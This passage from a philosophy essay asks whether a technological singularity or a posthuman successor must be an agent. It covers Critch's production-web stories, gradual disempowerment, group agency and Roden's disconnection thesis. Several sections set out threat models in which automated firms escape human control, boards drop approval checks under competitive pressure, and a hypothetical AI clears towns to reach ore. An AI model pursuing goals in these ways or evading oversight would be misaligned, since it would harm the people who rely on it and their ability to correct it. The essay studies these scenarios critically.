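Jebari and Lundborg contrast AlphaZero with an imaginary "Iron Ore AI" that desires to produce pig iron. Such a system might look harmless while it knew little, but as it learned more it could decide to clear away towns on top of ore. They say it would have been a general agent from the start, because its desire was always productive. They think nobody is likely to build one by mistake, though they do not defend this at length.

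It is hard to tell which desire a system has. If AlphaZero desires a winning position on its digital board, then by Jebari and Lundborg's definition it is disposed to do whatever it believes would produce one. If it came to believe that an engineer could rearrange the pieces, it would be disposed to persuade the engineer to do so. Jebari and Lundborg avoid this by including the rules of chess in the desire. But a program that has only ever played chess would make the same moves with either desire, so its games can't show which description is correct. Jebari and Lundborg can point out that AlphaZero's search covers only legal moves. This is a good reason to be confident about AlphaZero, but it doesn't apply to systems that interact with the world through language and software.

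*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects to the first step. If desires could come only from other desires, no AI could have acquired its first one. A program that learns to play the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up trying to win, because training changes the program. Jebari and Lundborg can class training as an outside influence, but someone could equally count the program and its training process as a single system that developed the desire from within. Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion therefore depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, which Abel and colleagues say is true of agency in general.

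A comment below the reply raises the case of language models. Much of the text they learn to predict was written by agents, so a model might learn how agents behave because doing so improves its predictions. A model trained on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word may also acquire abilities that a developer can easily turn to other purposes. If the developer then trains the model to complete tasks and connects it to other software, it may become a fairly general agent. Jebari and Lundborg's argument allows this, since the developer is an outside influence. The argument therefore does not rule out general agents that people deliberately set out to make.

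### What developers have built

AI companies are deliberately building agents and now use them for AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have agents that write code and run experiments, while people direct the work. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this work is already automated, and even if they knew that AI wrote most of the code, they could not tell from that who decided what the code should do. Writing the code for an experiment may also be easier to automate than interpreting its results.

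Development has gone the way Gwern predicted. The systems that speed up AI research are mostly agents that run programs, read the results and try again, rather than oracles that wait for a question. This doesn't establish that capability alone produces agency, because the companies were trying to build agents. They do so because "it makes business sense", according to the website of If Anyone Builds It. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to train an equally capable system while trying to keep it free of goals, and see whether it acquired any.

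The companies' use of agents is evidence that any singularity likely to happen in practice will involve artificial agents. More evidence of this kind could make that claim nearly certain, but it could not show that agents are logically necessary, because the loop of predictors would still be coherent. The practical claim could also become less likely. If governments restricted agents, or insurers refused to cover the damage they do, developers might find predictors more profitable.

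## Upheavals that no agent directs

Even if a real singularity would probably involve artificial agents, none of them would have to be in charge of it. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) imagines a system for allocating resources, Economics 2.0, that calculates supply and demand too fast for conscious beings to keep up. Roden uses it as an example of a world after a singularity. In his summary, the "narrative chain" of personal consciousness slows down human beings and even their enhanced descendants, so they drop out of the economy. Autonomous programs trade in their place, and a log of bids and requests replaces first-person experience. The system pulverises inhabited planets and converts them to more "productive" ends.

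A market of trading programs could dismantle an inhabited planet without any trader intending it. Each program might only buy materials where they were cheapest, but the planet would disappear piece by piece once buyers were willing to pay more for its materials than the inhabitants could pay to keep them.

### Capital as an intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further and identifies the economy itself with the emerging intelligence. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that this identity was the one question that had guided his work for twenty years. He claims that capitalism and artificial intelligence are heading for the same end (the "teleological" of the title) and are one process. His essay *Machinic Desire* (1993), quoted in d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, describes the history of capitalism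 as an invasion by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources.

Land's reason is that the growth of capital reinforces itself. Profits pay for machines, which raise output and bring in more profits. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could". He regards humanity as the temporary host of this loop, not its master. On this view, AI companies are only the latest place where investors pay for machines to take over human work.

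The feedback loop is real and explains how growth can continue without a planner, but it doesn't establish that the process has a goal. Bacteria in a dish also multiply faster as their numbers grow, and nobody concludes from this that the colony is trying to fill the dish. A critical essay in the journal e-flux says that Land makes capitalism "the ultimate agent of history", a claim that would need a further argument. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on his philosophy, accepts that he has identified real tendencies in capitalism, but doubts that capital is as detached from human subjectivity as he believes. People still own the profits, buy most of the products and make most of the investment decisions. This doubt would be much weaker if machines took over those decisions.

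### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories of how humanity could die out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, and the people in front change during the walk. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the particular agents who fill them.

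The first of Critch's stories runs like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to make management software, which studies a firm's cash flow and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that do not automate fall behind, so most of them do.
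3. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
4. One firm produces an engineering version of the software, which can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, machines replace all the workers at most of these firms. The workers receive generous payoffs.
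5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. People get so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that the firms have harmed anyone.
6. People eventually realise that the firms' objectives do not include human survival. By then the firms are too well defended, and too necessary, for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

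In the fourth step, software improves the software that runs the firms, which is the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate and keep the firms as customers, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. All three versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure that removes slow producers, whoever they are.

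He wrote the stories to end alike, so they illustrate robustness but don't prove it. Whether real competition would have this effect depends on how much it costs a firm to look after people. Suppose two groups of automated firms start equal in size and earn 20 per cent a year on what they own. The first group reinvests all its profits, while the second pays a quarter of them to human shareholders and so grows by 15 per cent a year. After 50 years, the first group is about 8.4 times as large as the second. After 100 years it is about 70 times as large, and the second group owns only 1.4 per cent of the total, though nobody attacked it or wanted it to shrink. But if the second group paid out just 1 per cent of its profits, it would still own about 46 per cent after 100 years. In both cases, the shareholders' income keeps rising. They would go hungry only if the other firms outbid them for land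 and water, or took these by force.

Software that obeyed its owners might still be unable to prevent this. Suppose a firm's software needs its board's approval for every large decision. A rival drops this requirement and closes its deals in a tenth of the time, so the board drops it too. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the checks, but a board that was the only one to keep them would lose deals to its rivals. More obedient software would not help, because the software already does what the boards tell it. The boards need an agreement with one another. Critch recommends both giving individual agents a stronger aversion to pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

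### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They assume no sudden jump in AI capabilities, so their scenario would count as a singularity only because of how deep the change is. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. AI would weaken both this control and this dependence. The dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

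In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers. People can buy things mainly because they earn wages. If AI systems did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and the economy would produce less of what people want. Expecting automation could also speed it up. A student who thinks that machines will soon draft contracts has less reason to train as a lawyer, and a shortage of lawyers gives firms another reason to buy the machines.

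Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. They give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A short prompt could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

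States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Automated police would not refuse orders as human officers can, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reason to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide many public services but allow their citizens little political power. They are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose influence. In absolute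 disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Oil income does not always reduce citizens' influence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

These changes could reinforce one another. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, for instance, it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments would keep responding to visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of people's place in the economy. Elections would continue, but representatives would mostly approve what AI systems recommended.

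*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, links the scenario to individual users. Teams of people and AI systems might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, yet outcompete them by being more efficient, without any team wanting that result.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also thinks the most serious disruption could come before the technology. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.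 Political movements and governments might drive much of it, and these look far more like agents than competitive pressure does.

According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), resistance might never start, because people judge cultural change by preferences that their culture gave them. If AI slowly altered those preferences, people would feel that they wanted something new, without any sense of loss. This may be true of some changes, but it is too strong as a general claim. Welsh speakers noticed that their children were switching to English and campaigned successfully for Welsh schools and a television channel. They could compare their children with their grandparents, and people living through a change in AI culture could make similar comparisons.

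Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. So they disagree with Jedlička about whether collective action can outweigh competition. It sometimes has, as in 1987, when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each country could have gained by letting the others bear the cost. But substitutes turned out to be fairly cheap, and giving up AI that did most of a country's work would be much more expensive.

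### Undirected or without agents

Drivers are agents, and together they can create a traffic jam that every one of them is trying to avoid. The production web is similar. Its boards, customers and regulators act as agents throughout, and its software probably does too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. Critch says that explanations based on agents and on competitive pressure are as compatible as chemistry and biology are when they describe the human body. His stories therefore support the claim that no agent has to aim at a singularity, but they do not describe a singularity without agents.

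Economics 2.0 comes closer to an upheaval that no agent directs. Suppose each trading program followed a fixed rule linking prices to bids, and programs that lost money ran out of funds and stopped. The economy could become more and more efficient through selection alone. As in the loop of predictors, the fixed parts would fail Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, but the process that selects them would do better on it. Drexler's AI services could trade in the same way.

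Formal models of these upheavals can also reintroduce an agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formalises the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe by modelling how a person's reliance on an AI adviser changes over time. But the adviser optimises something other than the person's power, so people could predict its behaviour by treating it as having a goal.

Critch prefers not to call his processes agents because he thinks it would cause confusion. For readers who want to, he suggests an informal test. The process must have a boundary that cuts across the boundaries of its host agents, and it must tend to continue when somebody interferes with one of them. This test is too easy to pass to be useful. The group walking to the restaurant passes it, and the traffic jam arguably does too, because it includes the drivers' movements but not their home lives and continues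 if one car leaves.

### When a group is an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit propose a stricter one in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, any agent, whether a person, a robot or a group, needs three things:

- **Representation.** It has states that depict how things are.
- **Motivation.** It has states that specify how things should be.
- **Action.** It can process these states and intervene when the world does not match what they specify.

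A group must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose that three directors agree to build a factory only if demand will grow and the factory can open on time. They judge the matter as follows:

| Director | Will demand grow? | Can it open on time? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
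| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion. The board could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and letting the results settle the decision. It would then build the factory, although two of the three directors think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group cannot always form its attitudes by taking a majority vote on each question. A group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members think and do, but they can differ from what most members believe. This is one reason List and Pettit think talk of a group's judgements is more than shorthand for talk of its members.

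An ordinary firm meets the conditions fairly well. Its accounts and sales reports represent its situation, its budget specifies its goals, and managers step in when the figures fall short. List and Pettit do not require the group itself to be conscious. They also allow that a group could in principle become an agent without its members intending to form one, so a firm could qualify even after software had replaced its staff.

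A wheat market does not meet the conditions for agency. Its prices carry information about scarcity, so they might count as a kind of representation, but nothing in the market specifies how things should be. In a famine, the price of grain rises where harvests fail. Merchants bring grain in if the hungry have money, but may ship it out to richer buyers if they do not. Either result may be profitable for the merchants, and neither means that the market has failed to achieve a goal.

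An automated economy might or might not be an agent. Each firm in the production web might be an agent while the web itself was only a market. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories agree to divide it between them to avoid a conflict. Each keeps its own aims and fortifies itself in case of war, so they have made a treaty without becoming a single agent. If they also adopted a common forecast and a common investment plan, and corrected their factories' output whenever it departed from the plan, together they would have all three features that List and Pettit require of an agent. This could happen through a series of minor software updates, so it might be hard to say when the economy became an agent.

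### Whether the label helps

In *Against Agents & Alienation*, Ramsahoye criticises the habit of describing large social systems as agents, such as the state as a "Leviathan" or destructive competition as "Moloch", a demon whose name the blogger Scott Alexander popularised for this purpose. Ramsahoye accepts that such images help people think about systems too large to picture. But he holds that no such agents exist, and that talking as if they did makes human actions look like the work of an alien power. For example, people who say that "the market" closed a hospital may not ask which officials voted to stop funding it.

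Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) have nearly the opposite worry in *Vectoral Agents*. They say that law and business assign blame and profit as if free individuals had produced outcomes that really came from people and technical systems together. A driver who follows a navigation app into a flooded road made a choice, but a full explanation would include the app. Both worries can be justified, since an account can leave out either the people or the technology.

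Neither settles whether the label "agent" is ever accurate. One way to decide is to check whether the label improves predictions, which is Dennett's criterion. Someone who knows that a supermarket chain is determined to match its rival's prices can predict that it will make a cut next week without knowing who sets the prices, and the prediction will probably hold even if the chief executive resigns. Saying that the market "wants" cheap labour also predicts that factories will move abroad. But saying that owners move factories to cut costs predicts this equally well, and it also predicts that they will stop when shipping costs more than they save on wages. So the label is useful for the supermarket chain but adds little for the market, which agrees with List and Pettit's conditions. Ramsahoye seems right about Moloch but too sweeping if he means to include well-organised firms and states.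 The description in terms of owners and costs is also more practical for anyone trying to prevent the outcome in Critch's story, because it identifies costs that a tax or a treaty could change.

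## Whether a posthuman successor must be an agent

An automated economy that outlived the people who built it would be their successor whether or not it was an agent. Roden has done more than most philosophers to define posthuman successors. His first definition did not mention agents, but his later ones do, so comparing them can show what requiring agency adds.

### The disconnection thesis

Roden uses the name speculative posthumanism for the claim that technical change could produce posthumans. He claims only that this is possible, not that it would be good. Transhumanists recommend using technology to enhance human abilities. According to a summary published by the think tank IEET, critical posthumanists reject the idea that a human being is a single rational self that stands apart from the world. Some think that people are already posthuman, whereas Roden thinks no posthumans exist yet.

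Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition, far beyond what any human can reach without new technology. Roden avoids such definitions because posthumans might lose some human abilities and gain others that people have no concept of. He also avoids saying that they would lack some essential human property. He starts instead from the system that people and their technology form together, which he calls the Wide Human. Something is widely human as long as it depends on this system to keep functioning and contributes to it. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and domesticated animals are widely human. Members of the species *Homo sapiens* are also narrowly human.

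A wide human descendant is the result of a technically mediated process that either a part of the Wide Human or an earlier wide human descendant has caused. If a company builds a robot and the robot builds another, both robots are wide human descendants. So is a child whose parents had her genes edited. The disconnection thesis then states that a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if:

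1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Great intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for disconnection. Roden noted in 2013 that people had to build and maintain AI systems and supply their power. An AI system that copied itself onto rented computers today would need power stations that people run, so it would still depend on the Wide Human.

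The bioethicist Nicholas Agar has proposed a simpler test, under which posthumans would arise when enhanced people could no longer breed with everyone else. Roden objects that this test doesn't cover beings that don't reproduce sexually, and that laboratories can already move genes between species that cannot interbreed. He keeps Agar's idea that a new group splits off from an old one, but in his account the new group splits from the whole system of people and technology.

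### Why a ruin is not posthuman

Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls something posthuman if it or its wide human ancestors originated in the Wide Human and it "now acts outside of it". Neither condition mentions agents, but he says he has stipulated that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise, any part of the Wide Human would become posthuman as soon as it stopped being useful to people. His examples are hulks, ruins and discarded mobile phones.

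The restriction is therefore a stipulation rather than a discovery about posthumans, since there are none to examine. It is useful if it excludes the discarded phone without also excluding the successors that the definition was meant to pick out.

The 2013 conditions might exclude some of the rubbish without requiring agency. A phone that somebody throws into a ditch has not ceased to belong to the Wide Human "as a result of technical alteration", because nobody altered it. However, a phone that a technician has stripped for parts did become useless through an alteration. A computer worm that spreads without benefiting anybody is also an awkward case, because it arguably contributes nothing to the Wide Human, although it depends entirely on people's computers. Roden's essay also describes disconnected beings as having "functional and replicative independence", meaning they can keep working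 and reproduce without the human network. The phone and the worm both fail this condition, which does not mention agency either.

Perhaps an even weaker condition would do, but it must require more than affecting the surroundings, because a ruined mill can do that by collapsing and diverting a stream. The website Critical Posthumanism describes new materialism as a school of thought that extends agency to inanimate things, treating them as "quasi agents" with tendencies of their own. Someone who accepted this view could not exclude the mill by saying that only agents disconnect.

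Requiring growth would exclude the mill and the phone, but not the coal fire under Centralia, Pennsylvania, which few people would call a successor to humanity. The fire has been burning in old mine workings since 1962, when people probably ignited it by burning rubbish nearby, and it spreads without anyone's help.

Self-maintenance is more promising, since a ruin does nothing to stop itself crumbling. The fire is a harder case because it does, in a sense, keep itself going: its heat drives gas out of the coal, and the burning gas produces more heat. But it can't change its behaviour when it reaches the end of a seam.

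### Functional autonomy

Roden's own account of agency, in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014), is close to this last condition. A minimal agent is a self-maintaining system. Its functional autonomy is its capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful in turn to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, for example, and learning a new skill increases it. 根村 (2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, gives the definition in five steps:

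1. Any autonomous system has functions, which are interdependent processes that it needs in order to exist at a particular time.
2. Whatever a function requires is a value for that function.
3. When a system produces a function, it thereby selects the values that go with it.
4. A system acquires functions by producing ones that are also of value to other autonomous systems.
5. An autonomous system that selects values and acquires functions is functionally autonomous.

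A fig tree illustrates the steps. Photosynthesis is one of its functions, and water and light are values for that function. Its figs shelter wasp larvae, and the wasps pollinate the tree. The tree needs the sun, but the sun is not part of the tree because its nuclear reactions do not depend on the tree. None of the steps involves beliefs, desires or intentions. As 根村 explains, a system can be an agent in this sense without representing itself or its way of life, and its functions can arise without anyone intending them to.

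The coal fire has at most a trace of functional autonomy, because this kind of autonomy depends on flexible organisation that can respond to change. A machine could have much more. Suppose a mining company builds an automated factory in a desert. The factory runs on sunlight, digs up its own raw materials, replaces worn parts and builds one complete copy of itself a year, and each copy does the same. The company then goes bankrupt and everyone leaves. If each factory takes up a hectare, after 21 years there will be about two million of them, covering an area the size of Wales.

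The factories meet the 2013 conditions, since the engineers altered the machinery so that it could run and multiply without people. But if their control program is fixed, they fail Kenton and colleagues' test of agency, like the script in the loop of predictors, and they have nothing much like the beliefs and desires in Davidson's account. They have some functional autonomy, and would have more if they could switch to a different ore when the first ran out. The fourth step is slightly difficult to apply, because a lone factory in an empty desert would have no other system to be useful to. A second factory could exchange spare parts with it, but it would be odd if the first became an agent only then.

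An automated economy gives a similar result. Suppose the firms in Critch's production web kept trading after the last person had died. Mines would supply smelters, smelters would supply robot makers, and the robots would repair the mines. If copper became scarce, its price would rise and firms would use aluminium instead. Because these processes depend on one another and adjust to change, the economy would have considerable functional autonomy. However, it might contain nothing that specified how things should be, in which case List and Pettit would not count it as a single agent. It would also be unclear when the economy disconnected, because Roden allows disconnection to happen by degrees, and the economy would still belong partly to the Wide Human as long as the firms sold some goods to people.

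The factories and the economy are more serious cases than the phone because anyone worried about what might replace humanity would want to know about them. A notion of agency strict enough to exclude them would make the definition less useful. Roden's minimal notion includes them, but it makes "agent" mean little more than a self-maintaining system that can adapt. A posthuman successor must be an agent in that sense because Roden stipulates it, but his stipulation doesn't require the successor to do things for reasons.

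### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Some philosophers would require much more. In *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), Daryl Wennemann draws on Immanuel Kant to equate true agency with personhood. On this view, a person is answerable to reasons, can reflect on himself and his world, and can belong to a moral community with shared norms. Roden calls this bounded posthumanism, because it limits in advance what posthuman agents could be like. They might be robots with strange bodies and habits, but they would still be social beings and would probably use language.

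Davidson's wider philosophy similarly limits what can be an agent. As Roden explains, Davidson argued that having a belief involves understanding that it might be mistaken, and that only creatures who assess one another's beliefs in a shared language can understand this. If action requires belief, then only language users can act, and the posthumans without language whom Roden imagines would not be agents, no matter what they built.

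Unbounded posthumanism drops these conditions and requires only functional autonomy. Roden's main argument for it challenges the claim that agents are made by taking part in shared practices. That claim needs an explanation of what makes behaviour part of a practice, such as keeping a promise, rather than a mere regularity. Roden thinks the most plausible explanation is that a competent interpreter would judge it to be part of the practice. But this interpreter must already be an agent of some kind, and the theory has not explained its agency. If the theory has to assume agents that it can't account for, it can't show that all agents must be like us.

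Wennemann could answer that no interpreter has to come first. A banknote is money because people accept it from one another, and nobody thinks the first person to accept one must have had some other kind of money in mind. Agents might make one another agents in the same way. This seems a fair reply for people, but it shows only that practices could produce agents, not that nothing else could. The bounded view would also have to deny agency to most animals. It is more convincing as an account of which successors people could argue with, make promises to and hold responsible, but someone deciding whether to let the desert factories multiply needs a wider category.

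Roden has since come to think that even self-maintenance is too narrow a requirement. In 2018 he asked what a system must keep constant to count as maintaining itself. Animals keep a boundary and often a steady temperature, but he saw no reason to assume that posthumans would have fixed tolerances of any kind. His extreme case is a "hyperplastic" agent, which could change any part of itself. Some ordinary animals also seem to be counterexamples. A Pacific salmon stops feeding when it returns to its river to spawn, and dies soon afterwards. It has stopped looking after itself, but it still seems to be an agent. A defender of the requirement could say that the lineage of salmon maintains itself, but then the agent would seem to be the lineage rather than the individual fish.

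Roden therefore describes a second form of unbounded posthumanism, in which the concept of an agent is as indeterminate as it can be. He accepts that under this form the disconnection thesis provides no criteria for recognising a disconnection when it happens. In his theory-fiction piece *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, he restates the thesis in terms of agents and adds, "No rules tell us who or what to talk to."

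Roden restricted successors to agents to exclude ruins, but this works only if there is some way to tell that a ruin is not an agent. If the concept of agency is entirely indeterminate, he has no principled reason to exclude the phone in the ditch. It would be safer to return to the independence he described in 2013 and require a successor to keep going or reproduce without people, and to adjust when circumstances change. This still excludes the phone and the coal fire, but leaves open what, if anything, the successor keeps constant, and whether to call it an agent.

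### Moral status without agency

Whether the successor is an agent may matter a great deal for ethics. A moral patient is something to which others can have duties. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that only conscious beings are moral patients. They draw on Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which appeals to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They would also include a "philosophical Vulcan", who feels neither pleasure nor pain but is consciously aware when its interests are frustrated. They admit that their suggestion needs more defence than they give it and may have trouble with ecosystems, which some people think matter morally although they are not conscious.

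Suppose that damage to the desert factories caused them pain, but that their repairs followed fixed rules and would have gone the same way without the pain. On the sentience view, smashing one for fun would wrong it, even though it was not an agent by Davidson's standard or by Kenton and colleagues'. If being in pain includes wanting it to stop, that want would still not make the factory an agent, because it could never affect anything the factory did and so would not explain any action.

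The opposite view is that only moral agents are moral patients. Formosa and colleagues report it without defending it, and note that philosophers commonly ascribe a view of this form to Kant. He held that people have direct duties only to rational agents. Their duties concerning animals are indirect, and depend on how treating animals in a certain way affects the people involved and other rational agents. On this view, the factories would have no claim of their own, however much pain they were in. If they were so remote that smashing them affected nobody's character or interests, there would be no indirect duty to spare them either. But a newborn baby cannot deliberate about what is right, and few people would accept that duties to the baby are only indirect. That seems a good reason to reject the view in this strict form.

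Becoming agents in Roden's minimal sense would not by itself make the factories moral agents. Formosa and colleagues use the philosopher Kenneth Himma's account, on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know what morality requires. A bear that steals a camper's food has plenty of functional autonomy but meets neither condition. The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Roden should have said more about the difference between agents and moral agents, and that he concentrates on reflection and deliberation and neglects moral motivation and emotion. Posthumans who reasoned better than people might still not care about doing what they had concluded was right.

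There could also be moral agents that are not moral patients. Formosa and colleagues imagine a machine without consciousness that identifies what is morally relevant in many unfamiliar situations, weighs conflicting principles and decides accordingly. They think it might count as a limited moral agent, but recognise that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will disagree. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders dismissed the idea of a moral agent that is not a patient as "utterly unrealistic", because they thought nothing could affect such an agent. But people can affect a machine without consciousness by breaking it, and this harms nobody. A society of such successors might keep its promises to humanity and, on the sentience view, still contain nobody whom humanity could wrong.

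### The posthuman impasse

Both views assume that people could learn enough about a successor to apply them. Roden doubts this, because posthumans might have experiences very unlike ours. Vinge speculated that rich connections between posthuman minds might be incompatible with a lasting self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggested something similar about swarms of mobile processing units. Such a being might have experiences but no sense of having a life that could go better or worse. Even someone who accepted the sentience view might not know how to judge its welfare.

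Roden calls the resulting difficulty an impasse. Human technology could produce posthumans, so people seem to have a duty to assess that prospect before contributing to it. If posthumans would be too alien for anyone to assess, people cannot fulfil this duty. But considering only the effects on humans would be irresponsible, given how much is at stake.

His way out has three steps:

1. Nobody can work out in advance what a disconnection would produce. People can learn this only by letting the process run, although after one disconnection they might be able to predict others of the same type.
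2. Posthumans would not be unintelligible in principle, because there is no human essence to fix what people can understand. There might even be go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways.
3. So people who want to assess posthuman lives have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves, where this would make such lives easier to understand.

One objection is that some disconnections might be disastrous, and that under a precautionary principle those who want to take a risk must first show that it is acceptable. Roden replies that a principle strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give a technology up. A more reasonable principle would require some evidence of danger, which he thinks will not exist until a disconnection is close. Similarly, nobody in the nineteenth century could have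 predicted the effects of computers from Gottlob Frege's and George Boole's work on logic. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Posthuman Life* also argues that precaution presupposes a control over technology that people do not have.

This reply is too quick. People can predict some important things about a successor. The engineers who designed the desert factory could calculate how much land its copies would cover without knowing whether it would feel anything. Control can also be partial. Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, one of the possible routes to posthumans that Roden lists, and nobody has credibly shown that it has produced a child. Wanting to know the answer also does not justify every way of finding out, just as wanting to know whether a mushroom is poisonous does not justify eating it.

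Roden himself raised a different problem in 2018. He wrote that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting their own deliberation, because the change may alter who is judging and by what standards. A man might refuse a drug that would make him indifferent to his children, but be glad of the change if he were given the drug anyway. His approval would be poor evidence that he had been wrong to refuse, since the drug would have produced it. The approval of people who had become posthuman would be open to the same doubt.

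Roden's solution also requires someone to make the assessment. If the successors were unfeeling factories that had spread over all the farmland, no humans would be left to study them, and the factories could not judge whether the change had been worthwhile.

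## Successors that can rewrite any part of themselves

Roden's hyperplastic agent could alter any part of itself, in as much detail as it liked, and remain an agent that could go on altering itself. It would be hard to predict because everything about it could change, unlike the desert factories, whose unchanging control program would make them easy to predict without referring to beliefs or desires. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden argues that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, would be useless for predicting such an agent, and that the agent could not use it on itself either.

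Roden's example is an agent with unpleasant memories that it associates with the taste of milk. A human being might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. The hyperplastic agent only has to find the groups of neurons involved, or whatever it has in place of neurons, and change the links so that remembering milk no longer triggers the unpleasant memories. It could alter a belief or a value in the same way. Roden took the idea from Omohundro's speculations about self-improving robots.

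Roden thinks an agent that can rewrite any part of itself could not reliably tell how a change would affect its mind. He bases this on Davidson's theory of how mental events relate to physical ones.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, starts from three principles:

- **Causal interaction.** Some mental events cause physical events or result from them. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for instance, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to cause the sinking.
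- **Causes fall under laws.** Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. A strict law takes account of everything that could prevent the effect, though it may give only a probability.
- **No strict laws cover the mental.** Nobody could use strict laws to predict or explain mental events.

The principles seem to conflict. When a ship's approach causes a lookout to believe that it is approaching, a physical event has caused a mental one. So a strict law must cover the two events, yet there are no strict laws about beliefs.

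Davidson's solution is that events cause one another however people describe them, but a law covers them only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of an explosion that destroys a bridge and is also the most newsworthy event of the day. The newsworthy event caused the collapse, but no law connects newsworthiness with collapsing bridges. A law would have to describe the explosion in other terms, such as pressure and heat. The lookout's coming to believe something must also have another description that fits a strict law. Davidson thinks only physics could supply such laws, so this description must be physical, which makes the mental event a physical event too. The theory is a monism because it holds that all events are physical, and anomalous because no strict laws cover mental events when they are described as mental.

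Davidson adds that the mental depends on the physical, a relation called supervenience. Two events cannot be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect, and nothing can change mentally without changing physically. He denies that this dependence provides laws, and says that even someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single mental event described in mental terms.

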